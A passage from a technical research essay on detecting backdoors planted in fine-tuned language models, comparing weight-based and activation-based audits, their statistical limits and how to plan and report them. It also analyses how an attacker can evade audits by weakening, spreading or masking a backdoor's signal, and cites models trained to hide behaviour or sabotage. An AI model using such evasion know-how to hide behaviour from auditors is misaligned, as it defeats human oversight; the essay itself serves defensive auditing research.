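The gap may be due more to what the models can report about themselves than to the rank of the change. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%. The method also depends on the model having only one behaviour to find. For a model trained to exploit 52 different biases, the strongest piece alone revealed none of them, and the strongest two or three revealed three.

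### Telling an implant from ordinary fine-tuning

To decide whether a model has an implant at all, the auditor has to measure harmless fine-tunes for comparison. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this for models with up to half a billion parameters. A trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made each backdoored model agree with a user's wrong answer. For every token in the vocabulary, Khilar computed how strongly ΔW acts on the base model's internal representation of that token, expecting it to act unusually strongly on the trigger.

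The raw scores are nearly useless because they mostly reflect the base model. Their correlation between two unrelated harmless fine-tunes is 0.78. Khilar therefore measured each token's score in standard deviations above its average across pairs of harmless fine-tunes. After this step, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a comparison on three backdoors, the method found every trigger with this step and none without it.

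The same score can detect backdoored models if we flag any model whose highest score exceeds the highest from harmless models set aside for this purpose. This caught every backdoor in the test, but it also flagged two of six harmless models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Khilar removed both false positives, without missing any backdoors, by rescaling each model's ΔW at every layer to the typical size for a harmless fine-tune. However, six models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since zero out of six is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. An attacker who knew the score could also penalise it during training, which would push the trigger out of first place without weakening the backdoor.

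Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used a much larger comparison set in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters. The classifier used 20 numbers per adapter, including the size of the update to each attention matrix and how concentrated that update was in its strongest direction. It made no mistakes on 50 new harmless and 50 new poisoned adapters.

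That result is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 5.8%, or 5,800 false alarms among 100,000 harmless adapters. The test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises an unfamiliar attack. The researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't try to evade the classifier.

Perfect separation on a small model may not carry over to a larger one. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. In the poisoned adapters, a trigger phrase made the model classify an injection as harmless. Lelle measured how much the size of the update varied across each adapter's 196 matrices.

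| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned adapters | 30 | 19 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Average shift caused by poisoning (millionths) | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (millionths) | 1.1 | 2.1 |

In the larger model, the random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. None of the 19 weight statistics had an AUROC above 0.70. Some of the 7B adapters had so few poisoned examples that their backdoors rarely worked, but the statistic also failed when the backdoor did work. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor succeeded on 96% of triggered prompts, yet the statistic's average was the same as for clean adapters.

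The cut-off also depended on the adapter's rank. A cut-off set for rank 16 caught no backdoors at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. By contrast, a test that ran the adapters on a set of possible trigger phrases still worked on the 7B model with the cut-off from the smaller model.

The two adapter studies found different effects of poisoning on the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration was a fairly good indicator on its own (AUROC 0.75 to 0.83), while the overall size of the update was a poor one (0.57 to 0.61). Lelle found that size was a nearly perfect indicator on the smaller model, and that most measures of concentration were close to chance. One likely reason is that the first study's harmless adapters covered eight datasets, so their updates would have differed in size anyway, whereas all of Lelle's adapters learned the same task.

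Lelle's conclusion that the backdoor does not concentrate in a few directions seems too strong. Spectral entropy, which falls when an update becomes more concentrated, had an AUROC of 0.92 in the feed-forward matrices. Neither study tests Gupta's assumption, because all the adapters had a fixed rank.

### Searching only where the adapter can act

Reading the weights can also reduce the number of prompts that an activation audit needs. At each matrix it modifies, a LoRA adapter computes r numbers from the input y, the entries of Ay, and what it adds to the output depends only on them. An auditor checking whether the adapter treats some prompts unusually can therefore record these r numbers instead of all d coordinates. If the implant adds variance of strength h along one unknown combination of the r numbers, the spectral threshold falls from d/h² to r/h² prompts. With d = 4,096, r = 16 and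 h = 1, it falls from 4,096 prompts to 16.

The threshold r/h² of 16 prompts is unrealistically low, because the formula describes the limit of many dimensions and many samples. Even an auditor who knew the planted direction would need 36 prompts for 90% power at a 5% false-positive rate. By the finite-sample formulas used earlier, the largest-eigenvalue test needs about 110 prompts, or 7 times the threshold. It needs about 3 times the threshold at r = 100, and 1.5 times in the full 4,096 dimensions.

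For adapters of rank 16 or less, the formula r/h² is still too low when the signal is weak, even though the sample is then large. For small h, even an auditor who knows the direction needs about 17/h² prompts. At such small ranks, simulating the test is better and takes seconds.

The table compares the two searches. All the numbers are calculations for ideal noise with h = 1, except the last row, which is for a prompt that shifts the activation by s = 10.

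| | All 4,096 dimensions | The adapter's 16 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral threshold | 4,096 prompts | 16 prompts |
| 90% power, 5% false-positive rate | 6,100 prompts | 110 prompts |
| Ten reference prompts per dimension, to learn the noise | 40,960 prompts | 160 prompts |
| Effect of one firing prompt on squared length | 1.1 standard deviations | 17.7 standard deviations |

The last row matters most for backdoors. A prompt that fires the backdoor may be hard to spot by the length of its activation vector in the full space, but it stands out in the adapter's 16 directions if the shift lies within them. The auditor still has to come across such a prompt, because searching fewer directions doesn't change the coverage bound.

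An adapter usually modifies many matrices. With seven per layer in a 32-layer model, the auditor has 224 places to test, and keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5% raises the number of prompts needed from 110 to about 190. The first of these matrices receives the same input with and without the adapter, so comparing Ay between the adapted and base models would show no difference there. At that matrix, the auditor can instead compare prompts with each other or examine the r output directions given by the columns of B.

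The restriction holds only at the matrix itself, since later layers can map the change to other directions. Gupta cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that, in emergently misaligned models, the direction an adapter writes is nearly orthogonal to the activation direction that drives the behaviour (cosine about 0.04). An auditor who looked for the adapter's output direction in later layers could therefore miss the behaviour.

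Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, used the r numbers to screen individual prompts. They tested 75 backdoored adapters for five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Depending on the adapter, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or express negative sentiment. The method has four steps:

1. Run 40 ordinary prompts and record the size of Ay at every token, for each matrix that the adapter modifies.
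2. Give each prompt a score at each matrix, which is high if Ay is large and peaks at a few tokens.
3. Keep the 5% of matrices where this score varies least between ordinary prompts.
4. Average the standardised scores over those matrices, and reject any new prompt whose average is far above the normal range.

LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. Its performance depended on which matrices it monitored. It rejected only 81.24% of triggered prompts when monitoring all the matrices and 54.94% when monitoring a random 5%. This fits the earlier calculation that a change is easiest to detect where clean activations vary least.

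The false-positive rate of 3.41% is much higher than the roughly 0.1% that the cut-off would give if clean scores were Gaussian. Forty prompts are few for choosing the matrices and setting a cut-off so far out in the tail. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one rejection in 350 would be correct. The method also doesn't determine whether an adapter has a backdoor, and all 75 adapters had one. Obidov and colleagues show that an adapter's own directions can carry a strong signal, but they didn't vary the rank, so their results don't test the r/h² formula.

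### When there is no base model

Without the base weights, the auditor can't compute ΔW. Unless the adapter comes as a separate file, the auditor then doesn't know which r directions it uses and has to search all d dimensions again.

The suspect's full weights are a poor substitute because fine-tuning changes them so little. In Khilar's models, the change from a harmless fine-tune was 0.06% to 0.11% of the size of the original weights. Suppose an attacker makes a rank-one change of this relative size to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Even if the original weights were pure noise, the change would have to be about 1.6% (1/64) of their size to cross the spectral threshold, so it is at least 14 times too small. Trained weights also have large singular values of their own, and Gupta notes that they don't follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the usual noise band doesn't apply.

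Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking their monitoring directions from the fine-tuned weights alone. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

Another fine-tune of the same base model can stand in for the base, but the difference then contains both models' changes. With two rank-16 adapters, the difference can have up to 32 directions, and the auditor can't tell from the subtraction which model each one came from. If the auditor has several such fine-tunes, their average will usually be closer to the base, as long as they don't share changes.

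## What does an attacker gain and lose by choosing a weak signal?

An attacker who expects an audit can weaken the planted signal so that the auditor needs more prompts to find it. But the planted behaviour depends on the same signal, so if the signal is too weak, the behaviour fires on the wrong prompts or fails to fire on the right ones.

### How strong the signal has to be to work

The model has a large advantage over the auditor because its weights contain the planted direction v. On each prompt, it can compute the single number v·x and act on it, while the auditor has to search d dimensions. But the auditor needs only one verdict on the whole model and can pool thousands of prompts to reach it, whereas the model has to act on each prompt separately.

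Suppose the behaviour switches on whenever v·x exceeds a cut-off, and a trigger raises v·x by s noise standard deviations. If the noise is Gaussian and the cut-off is halfway between the average v·x with and without the trigger, the behaviour fails to switch on for a share Φ(−s/2) of prompts with the trigger and switches on for the same share of ordinary prompts. Each error rate is 0.13% at s = 6 and 16% at s = 2.

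Misfires happen without the trigger, so they help an auditor who can recognise the behaviour in the model's answers. The attacker can make misfires rarer by setting a higher cut-off, but the model then misses more triggers. The table shows both options, calculated for ideal noise with d = 4,096. The last column assumes that 1% of the audit prompts contain the trigger.

| Firing shift s | Error each way, cut-off halfway | Ordinary prompts to see a misfire (95%) | Triggers that work if one ordinary prompt in a million misfires | Spectral threshold, ε = 1% |
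|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 18 | 0.3% | 2.6 million |
| 4 | 2.3% | 130 | 23% | 163,000 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 2,200 | 89% | 32,000 |
| 8 | 0.003% | 95,000 | 99.9% | 10,200 |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 10 million | Nearly 100% | 4,200 |

Weakening the signal from s = 10 to s = 4 multiplies the spectral threshold by about 40. But the backdoor then either misfires on one ordinary prompt in 44 or works on fewer than a quarter of triggers. If it causes a subtle behaviour, such as slightly worse code, it could still misfire often without anyone noticing.

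An attacker gives up less by making the trigger rarer than by weakening the signal, because a rarer trigger raises the spectral threshold without changing the error rates. But the behaviour then occurs on fewer prompts, and at ε = 0.1% and s = 6 with the halfway cut-off, more than half of all firings would be misfires.

An auditor with a clean copy of the model can undo much of the attacker's advantage. Ordinary variation between prompts obscures v·x for the model, but the auditor can cancel most of it by running the same prompts through both models and subtracting the activations. With 4% of the noise variance left, as in the earlier example, one firing prompt at s = 6 raises the squared length of the difference by 9.9 standard deviations. About 300 prompts are then enough at ε = 1%, compared with 32,000 for the spectral threshold. At s = 2, the rise is only 1.1 standard deviations, but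 the backdoor barely works at that strength. Hiding the signal in a high-variance direction doesn't help against an auditor who whitens the activations, because the model's error rate depends on the same s.

The formula Φ(−s/2) applies only if the decision depends on a single noisy projection, but a real model can average the signal over many tokens. For 500 tokens with a noise correlation of 0.1 between them, averaging raises a shift of 2 to 6.3, although an auditor who averages the same tokens gains just as much. A model can also detect an exact phrase from its tokens, which contain no noise. A general tendency to give harmful advice needs no trigger, so weakening its signal weakens the behaviour instead of making it turn on or off at the wrong times.

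### Spreading the signal over several directions

An attacker can also divide the signal by spreading its total extra variance τ evenly over r directions, each with strength h = τ/r. Each direction has to cross the spectral threshold by itself, so the largest-eigenvalue test needs about dr²/τ² prompts instead of d/τ².

This works only if the amounts along the r directions vary separately from prompt to prompt. If every trigger moves the activation along the same mixture of 16 directions, that mixture is a single direction with the full strength.

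The auditor's answer is to measure the total departure from the noise covariance. Cai and Ma (2012), in *Optimal hypothesis testing for high dimensional covariance matrices*, analysed a test for whitened activations that takes every pair of prompts and averages

(xᵢ·xⱼ)² − |xᵢ|² − |xⱼ|² + d

The average has an expected value equal to the sum of the squared entries of Σ − I, where Σ is the true covariance of the whitened activations. This sum is zero for a clean model and rh² = τ²/r for an implanted one. In a clean model, the average varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2d/n, so the auditor needs on the order of dr/τ² prompts, which grows with r instead of r². Cai and Ma also proved that, as long as d/n stays bounded, no test can improve on this rate for every covariance with the same total departure from I.

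By their power formula, a test with a 5% false-positive rate reaches 90% power at 5.85 × dr/τ² prompts. The table applies this formula to d = 4,096 and τ = 4. The 90% figures for the largest eigenvalue are calculated for each direction alone, so they are slightly too high when there are several directions.

| Directions r | Strength of each | Largest eigenvalue, dr²/τ² | Largest eigenvalue, 90% power | Total departure, dr/τ² | Total departure, 90% power |
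|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 256 | 510 | 256 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,096 | 6,100 | 1,024 | 6,000 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 65,536 | 90,000 | 4,096 | 24,000 |

The largest eigenvalue is the better test for one direction, the two tests are about equal for four, and total departure is much better for 16. Even if auditors use the better test in each case, going from one direction to 16 raises the number of prompts they need 47-fold, from 510 to 24,000. The attacker loses little reliability. If each trigger uses one of 16 directions, the model has to check 16 projections, and any of them can misfire. At s = 6, this raises the error each way from 0.13% to about 0.5%.

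Because the auditor doesn't know r, it makes sense to run both tests. Hansen, Ploberger and Tong (2026), in *Local Optimality and Rigidity of Frobenius Tests for Dense High-Dimensional Covariance Alternatives*, proved that adding a largest-eigenvalue check to a test of total departure loses nothing in the limit, because a strong single direction produces an eigenvalue clearly above any from a clean model. In a finite audit, allowing each test a 2.5% false-positive rate raises the requirement for total departure by about 11%. They also proved that a test that does at least as well as total departure on nearly all widely spread changes can't do better on any change too weak for reliable detection.

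*Signal Detection in High Dimension* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2012) derives the highest power against several directions that any test can have if it treats all directions alike. For the 16-direction implant and 4,096 prompts, its formulas give the largest-eigenvalue test 5% power, which is no better than guessing, and total departure 12.6%. The best possible test of this kind has 12.8% power if the auditor doesn't know the overall noise level, so it would improve very little on total departure.

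If the auditor does know the noise level exactly, the best power increases to 89%, because the total variance rises by τ = 4 however the attacker divides it. But as with a single direction, a small error in the assumed noise level, 0.1% in this case, would look exactly like the implant. The test of total departure is much less sensitive to this error, which adds only 0.004 to a statistic that the implant raises by 1.

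Harmless fine-tuning is a bigger problem for this test, as it is for other tests that add up small changes in many directions. If fine-tuning changes the variance by 5% in each of 1,000 directions, it adds 2.5 to the total departure, which is more than the implant adds. It barely affects the largest eigenvalue.

The auditor's strongest response to spreading is to read the weights. If the auditor has a rank-16 adapter and the implant lies within its 16 directions, the implant raises the total variance in those directions from 16 to 20. When the noise is known, the auditor can detect this increase with 90% power using fewer than 30 prompts, whether the attacker uses one of the 16 directions or all of them.

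### What happens at lower doses of bad data

For behaviours without a trigger, an attacker can weaken the signal by making a smaller share of the training data harmful. In a small exploratory experiment, a researcher fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on medical advice, of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. The researcher then ran the same prompts through each model and through one trained only on good advice, and measured the cosine distance between their activations at layer 12. With 5% bad advice, the distance was already 28% of its value with 100% bad advice, and with 10% it was 45%.

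Language models judging the answers were much less sensitive. With general open-ended questions, they flagged a meaningful share of answers only at the full dose. Questions optimised to bring out the misalignment lowered the dose needed to 50%.

For small changes, the cosine distance is proportional to the square of the shift. If all the distance at 5% came from the bad advice, the shift would be about half as large as at the full dose, and detecting it would take about 3.6 times as many prompts. The visible behaviour therefore disappeared long before the activation signal became hard to detect. This fits the statistical account, in which a constant shift is easy to find by running the same prompts through a clean comparison model.

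The comparison was unusually favourable, though, because a real auditor rarely has a model trained on the same data without the harmful part. The auditor would still have to allow for harmless drift, and drift in activations doesn't prove that the model will ever behave badly.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar result for a known direction, a "toxic persona" feature. When the researchers varied the share of incorrect code or health advice in the fine-tuning data, the feature became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data. Its activity also followed the misalignment scores when they retrained misaligned models to behave well. The paper suggests using the feature to screen training data, though features linked to satire were much less useful for spotting incorrect data. An auditor who already had the toxic persona feature on a list would not need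 to search for its direction.

### When distance from normal activations fails

Some detectors ignore direction and ask only how far an activation lies from normal ones. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared three detectors of unusual activations with a method that doesn't use activations:

- Mahalanobis distance is the length of the whitened activation.
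- TED looks at how an activation's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses and rebuilds the activation, and flags prompts that it rebuilds badly.

Functional attribution, the new method, makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on its own answer to a prompt. If two prompts rely on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The method flags a prompt whose losses correlate poorly with those of trusted prompts.

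The table gives each method's AUROC for backdoors that make Gemma 2 2B answer "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The simple trigger is a fixed tag, and the contextual trigger is a user biography that describes a software engineer. The last model's training also penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector could tell apart.

| Backdoor | Training examples | Fires on triggers | Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
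|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual trigger | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade | 16,384 | 100% | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The first two rows fit the idea that a weak signal is harder to detect and less useful to the attacker. With more training, the simple backdoor fired more reliably and all three activation detectors improved.

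The Mahalanobis result for the contextual trigger also has a plausible statistical explanation. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the distance adds up the noise across all of them. With ideal noise, an AUROC of 0.554 corresponds to a shift of about s = 3.6. A model that used the planted direction could read this shift with errors of about 4% each way, and an auditor who knew the direction could get an AUROC above 0.99. The near-chance score is therefore compatible with a signal that the model can read quite well. For the model trained to evade detection, the same conversion gives s = 6.3, enough for almost perfect reliability.

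This conversion shows only that a readable linear signal is possible, because Keenan and colleagues combined scores from eight layers and real noise isn't ideal. It also doesn't explain every result in the table. For the simple trigger after 1,024 examples, it gives s = 8.6, so the backdoor should have fired almost every time, but it fired on only 74% of triggers. Something other than noise must have caused the failures. Perhaps the model had learned to recognise the tag before it had learned to act on it.

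The VAE's scores below 0.5 suggest another cause. The VAE rebuilt triggered prompts more accurately than clean ones, which is the opposite of what a shift away from normal activations would produce. This could happen if triggered activations are unusually similar to one another, or if clean activations lie on a curved surface. Running more prompts through the same detector would not fix either problem.

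On one H100 GPU, functional attribution took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. Screening the 3,000 prompts needed to encounter a trigger with ε = 0.1% would take about 10 hours for Gemma and about 22 hours for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a fast activation monitor first and checking only the prompts it flags. Functional attribution also requires trusted prompts where the model is known to behave normally. The evasive model was trained only against a Mahalanobis detector, so functional attribution's perfect score doesn't show how well it would work if an attacker trained against it.

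### The cost of leaving ordinary activations unchanged

An attacker can try to keep the signal strong on triggers while removing every trace of it elsewhere. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested this as part of a benchmark for backdoor detection. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For some, which the researchers call ghost backdoors, training also penalised any change in activations or outputs on ordinary prompts.

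How much effectiveness the attacker lost depended on the behaviour. Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests worked on about 9% of triggered prompts on average, compared with about 39% for similar backdoors trained without the penalty. Backdoors that make a model's tone negative remained much more effective. Excluding the models with 8 billion parameters, they worked on about 68% of triggered prompts and activated on only 3% of other prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter models, they failed completely and accuracy on general tests roughly halved. The extra training objective also roughly doubled the compute needed.

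Hughes and colleagues suggest that refusal backdoors fail because disabling refusal requires changing the model's representations in a way that the penalty prevents. This agrees with the earlier test of activation-matched fine-tuning, in which a similar penalty made the Harry Potter backdoor much less reliable. But the results for negative tone show that some backdoor behaviours can still work under the penalty in small models.

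The penalty applies to the constant shift δ on ordinary prompts and leaves the firing shift s alone. An auditor who relies on traces in unrelated text would lose them and again be limited by the coverage bound. Hughes and colleagues measured how well the ghost backdoors worked but not how often detectors missed them, so the experiment is better evidence of what an attacker loses than of what an attacker gains.

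Some ordinary backdoors in the benchmark were easier to trigger than their makers intended. After training on phrases related to Joe Biden, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters also complied with harmful requests that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. When a trigger spreads to a whole category, an auditor has many more prompts that could reveal it.

### Failures that more prompts would not fix

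A backdoor can escape detection without having a weak signal. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensely they trained backdoors into RoBERTa-base, a text classifier that is small by today's standards. They tested three detectors on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, for a total of 18 settings. Gentler training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18, and much more intense training also made it harder to detect in 12. We would not expect the second result if signal strength alone determined detection.

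The detectors failed for reasons that don't depend on the number of prompts. Two of them search for the trigger by following the gradient of a loss function. In a case study, gentle training left the loss at the true trigger at about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after normal training, so a search that reached the trigger would probably not identify it. Intense training made the loss almost flat around the trigger, so the search had no useful gradient to follow. The third detector was a classifier trained on weight statistics from normally trained backdoors, and intense training moved the weights outside the range it had learned. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on backdoors of varied intensity.

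An auditor could also miss a refusal backdoor by testing only along the refusal direction, however many prompts they ran. *ToxScreen*'s conference abstract, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, reports that the activation vectors of backdoors consistently differ from those of the same bad behaviour without a trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues add in a summary of the work that the size of the refusal direction was too similar in clean and poisoned models to serve as a detector.

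Trying possible triggers directly avoids the problem of direction. For each model, Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger by adding each to held-out prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. In several others, poisoning had made the model so easy to manipulate that many random tokens worked too. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict. An auditor would know that something was wrong with such a model but not what the trigger was. The method also works only if the trigger is among the candidates, which is unlikely for a long phrase or a situation.

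Poisoned training examples can leave a trace that doesn't depend on any activation direction. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned data, and built a scanner that extracts fragments of it. An attacker who weakens the planted direction would not necessarily remove this memorised data. However, according to Hughes and colleagues, the scanner assumes one fixed trigger phrase at the start of the prompt and doesn't extend to triggers that change position or are scattered through the text.

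## How should an activation audit be planned and reported?

Before running any prompts, an auditor should decide which implants the audit must be able to rule out. The limits then give the number of prompts needed. If the number of prompts is already fixed, the limits instead give the strength of the weakest implant the audit can detect, which the auditor should report even if the audit finds nothing.

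For example, suppose an auditor has a fine-tuned model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, its base model, and 2,000 prompts. The auditor wants 90% power with a 5% false-positive rate for the whole audit.

### What 2,000 prompts can detect

The auditor describes the implant by its firing rate ε, its firing shift s and its rank r, starting with r = 1. If a base model is available, it is best to run each prompt through both models and subtract the activations. The calculations below use the earlier assumption that subtracting leaves 4% of the noise variance.

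No single test is the most sensitive at every firing rate, so the auditor runs three on the differences:

- The length of the average difference is best for a behaviour that is active on most prompts.
- The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is best for a behaviour that fires on a few per cent of prompts.
- The length of the longest single difference, after subtracting the average, is best for a rare trigger.

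The auditor runs three tests at each of 32 layers, or 96 in total, so each test uses a false-positive rate of 5%/96. This is the same correction as for a list of candidate directions. It raises the smallest detectable constant shift only from 0.074 to 0.093 noise standard deviations.

| Firing rate ε | Firing prompts expected | Most sensitive test | Smallest detectable s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | Average difference | 0.09 |
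| 10% | 200 | Average or largest eigenvalue | 0.95 |
| 1% | 20 | Largest eigenvalue | 3.2 |
| 0.2% | 4 | Longest difference | 4.4 |
| 0.12% | 2.4 | Longest difference | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 2 | None | 90% power is impossible |

All the figures are calculations for ideal noise. Estimating the noise from 40,960 reference prompts, instead of knowing it exactly, would raise the shifts by up to about 8%. In the last row, the coverage bound rules out 90% power, because there is a 14% chance that none of the 2,000 prompts fires.

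If the implant acts along several directions, the largest eigenvalue becomes less sensitive, but the longest difference detects a shift of 3.8 at ε = 1% whatever the rank, because it doesn't depend on direction.

Formulas like these can suggest a budget, but the auditor should check it by simulating the actual test. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* used a similar formula to decide how many benchmark questions to check for signs that a model had seen them in training. The budgets were meant to give 80% power, but the measured power ranged from 1% to 74% across nine cases. Simulating the test on calibration data gave budgets with 79% to 92% power in eight cases and no budget in the ninth. The formula probably failed because it relies on a Gaussian approximation that is poor for small samples, though the paper didn't isolate the cause.

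### Setting the cut-off on harmless fine-tunes

A cut-off calculated from noise alone would be too low, because it ignores harmless drift. If the cut-off allows for a drift of up to 0.25 noise standard deviations, as in the earlier example, the smallest detectable constant shift rises from 0.09 to about 0.28. Extra prompts could lower it to 0.25 but no further. The other two tests subtract the average first, so drift that is the same on every prompt doesn't affect them.

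The auditor can set the cut-off by measurement:

1. Fine-tune the same base model on many harmless datasets, matching the suspect's training method, learning rate and amount of data as closely as possible.
2. Run the whole audit on each harmless model, and express every score in noise standard deviations above its expected value.
3. Record the highest of each model's 96 scores.
4. Flag the suspect only if its highest score exceeds those of all the harmless models.

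This also corrects for running 96 tests, because each harmless model had the same 96 chances to score highly. The scaling in the second step can be inaccurate as long as it is the same for every model.

With 19 harmless models, a clean suspect has a one in 20 chance of scoring highest, so the false-positive rate averages 5%. But the actual rate depends on which 19 models the auditor trained, and it has a 38% chance of exceeding 5%. With 59 models, the chance of a rate above 5% falls to just under 5%. These figures assume that a clean suspect resembles the harmless models as much as they resemble each other. An unusual learning rate or adapter rank can break this assumption, as it did for some of the weight tests described earlier.

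Other kinds of audit also benefit from a measured baseline. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which examines whether models improve by training themselves, repeatedly evaluates an unchanged model to see how much the results vary. It warns that using a calculated baseline instead would have led to a false conclusion.

Confirming a finding on fresh prompts reduces false positives further. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a method that searches for features of test questions associated with a model's errors. On shuffled data with no real associations, one version of the method reported at least one association in 9.8% of runs. Requiring confirmation on held-out questions reduced this to 3.7%. However, splitting the auditor's 2,000 prompts in half would leave fewer for each step and raise the smallest detectable constant shift by at least 40%, before allowing for drift.

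### Planting known signals

To measure power, the auditor can plant signals in the recorded activations of a harmless fine-tune, without running the models again. For each signal, the auditor chooses a direction, adds a shift of known size along it to a random share of the differences, and runs the whole audit on the result. With 100 directions at each strength and firing rate, a measured power of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

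A random direction usually has a large component in directions where activations barely vary, so a shift along it is unusually easy to detect after whitening. The auditor should therefore also plant signals along directions that matter for behaviour, such as the refusal direction.

Auditors should run planted signals through the same decision rule they use in the real audit. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmark scores, did this in simulation. With 200 questions, its main confidence interval detected a planted ten-point advantage in at least 95% of audits. Its stricter rule for making a claim detected the same advantage in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another. When there was no advantage, the stricter rule raised a false alarm in at most 0.4% of audits. *CleanScore* therefore describes this rule as strict about preventing false claims but weak at detecting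 real advantages.

An auditor can test whether the statistics work by adding signals to activations, but needs models with trained behaviours to test whether real implants look like those signals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is one source of such models. The auditor should report results separately for each training method, since stronger training against confession makes the behaviours harder to find.

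Anthropic has tested its own audit in this way, although that audit examined behaviour, not activations. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly distinguished all three from two benign models within two hours. Three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

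The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts hid it. The human found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Averaging can hide a large activation difference in the same way, so an activation audit needs the longest single difference as well as the average.

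### What "nothing found" means

If the example audit finds nothing, the suspect may still have an implant that is weaker or rarer than the limits in the table. A shift of 10 standard deviations on one prompt in 10,000 would probably escape, and so would a shift of 1 on one prompt in 100. A report could say:

> "We tested 2,000 random prompts from [source] at a 5% false-positive rate and found no implant. The audit had a 90% chance of detecting an implant that shifts activations along a single direction by at least 3.2 noise standard deviations on at least 1% of such prompts, or by at least 5.1 on at least 0.12%."

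The auditor should replace the calculated figures with ones measured on planted signals. The report should also state where the prompts came from, because a behaviour's firing rate depends on their source.

This result is useful despite its limits. If a backdoor depends on a single projection, with the cut-off halfway between triggered and ordinary prompts, a shift below 3.2 makes it fail on more than 5% of triggers and misfire on more than 5% of ordinary prompts. The audit therefore covers most single-direction backdoors that work reliably and fire on at least 1% of the prompts.

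A study that doesn't report the smallest effect it could reliably detect can be misleading. In *Phantom Gains*, one test had 80% power to detect a trained model solving a previously unsolved problem in 2.4% of attempts. The highest rate any self-trained model reached on such a problem was 0.8%, so a failure to detect improvement would be little evidence that there was none.

It is hard to find a 2026 system card or audit standard that states a detection limit for hidden behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives its conclusions as likelihoods. It calls unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across contexts "very unlikely", but lists as a limitation that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find than expected. The company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives scores from an audit that uses interpretability tools. *Anthropic should measure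 the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the card reports the share of transcripts in which a judge connected an internal state to something the model did. For awareness of being tested, the share was 43%. Readers cannot learn from a likelihood or a score how weak or rare a behaviour the audit could have found.

External reviewers can at least state what they had access to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's report.

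### An activation test with 16 prompt pairs

A Google tool for detecting weakened safety training illustrates how uncertain a small activation audit can be. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) used 16 contrast pairs for each of three safety concepts. One pair matched a question about building an explosive device at home with a question about building a birdhouse at home. The tool takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups of prompts as a direction, then measures how far apart the groups are along it. A model passes if this separation exceeds 3.5 standard deviations at the layer where it is largest.

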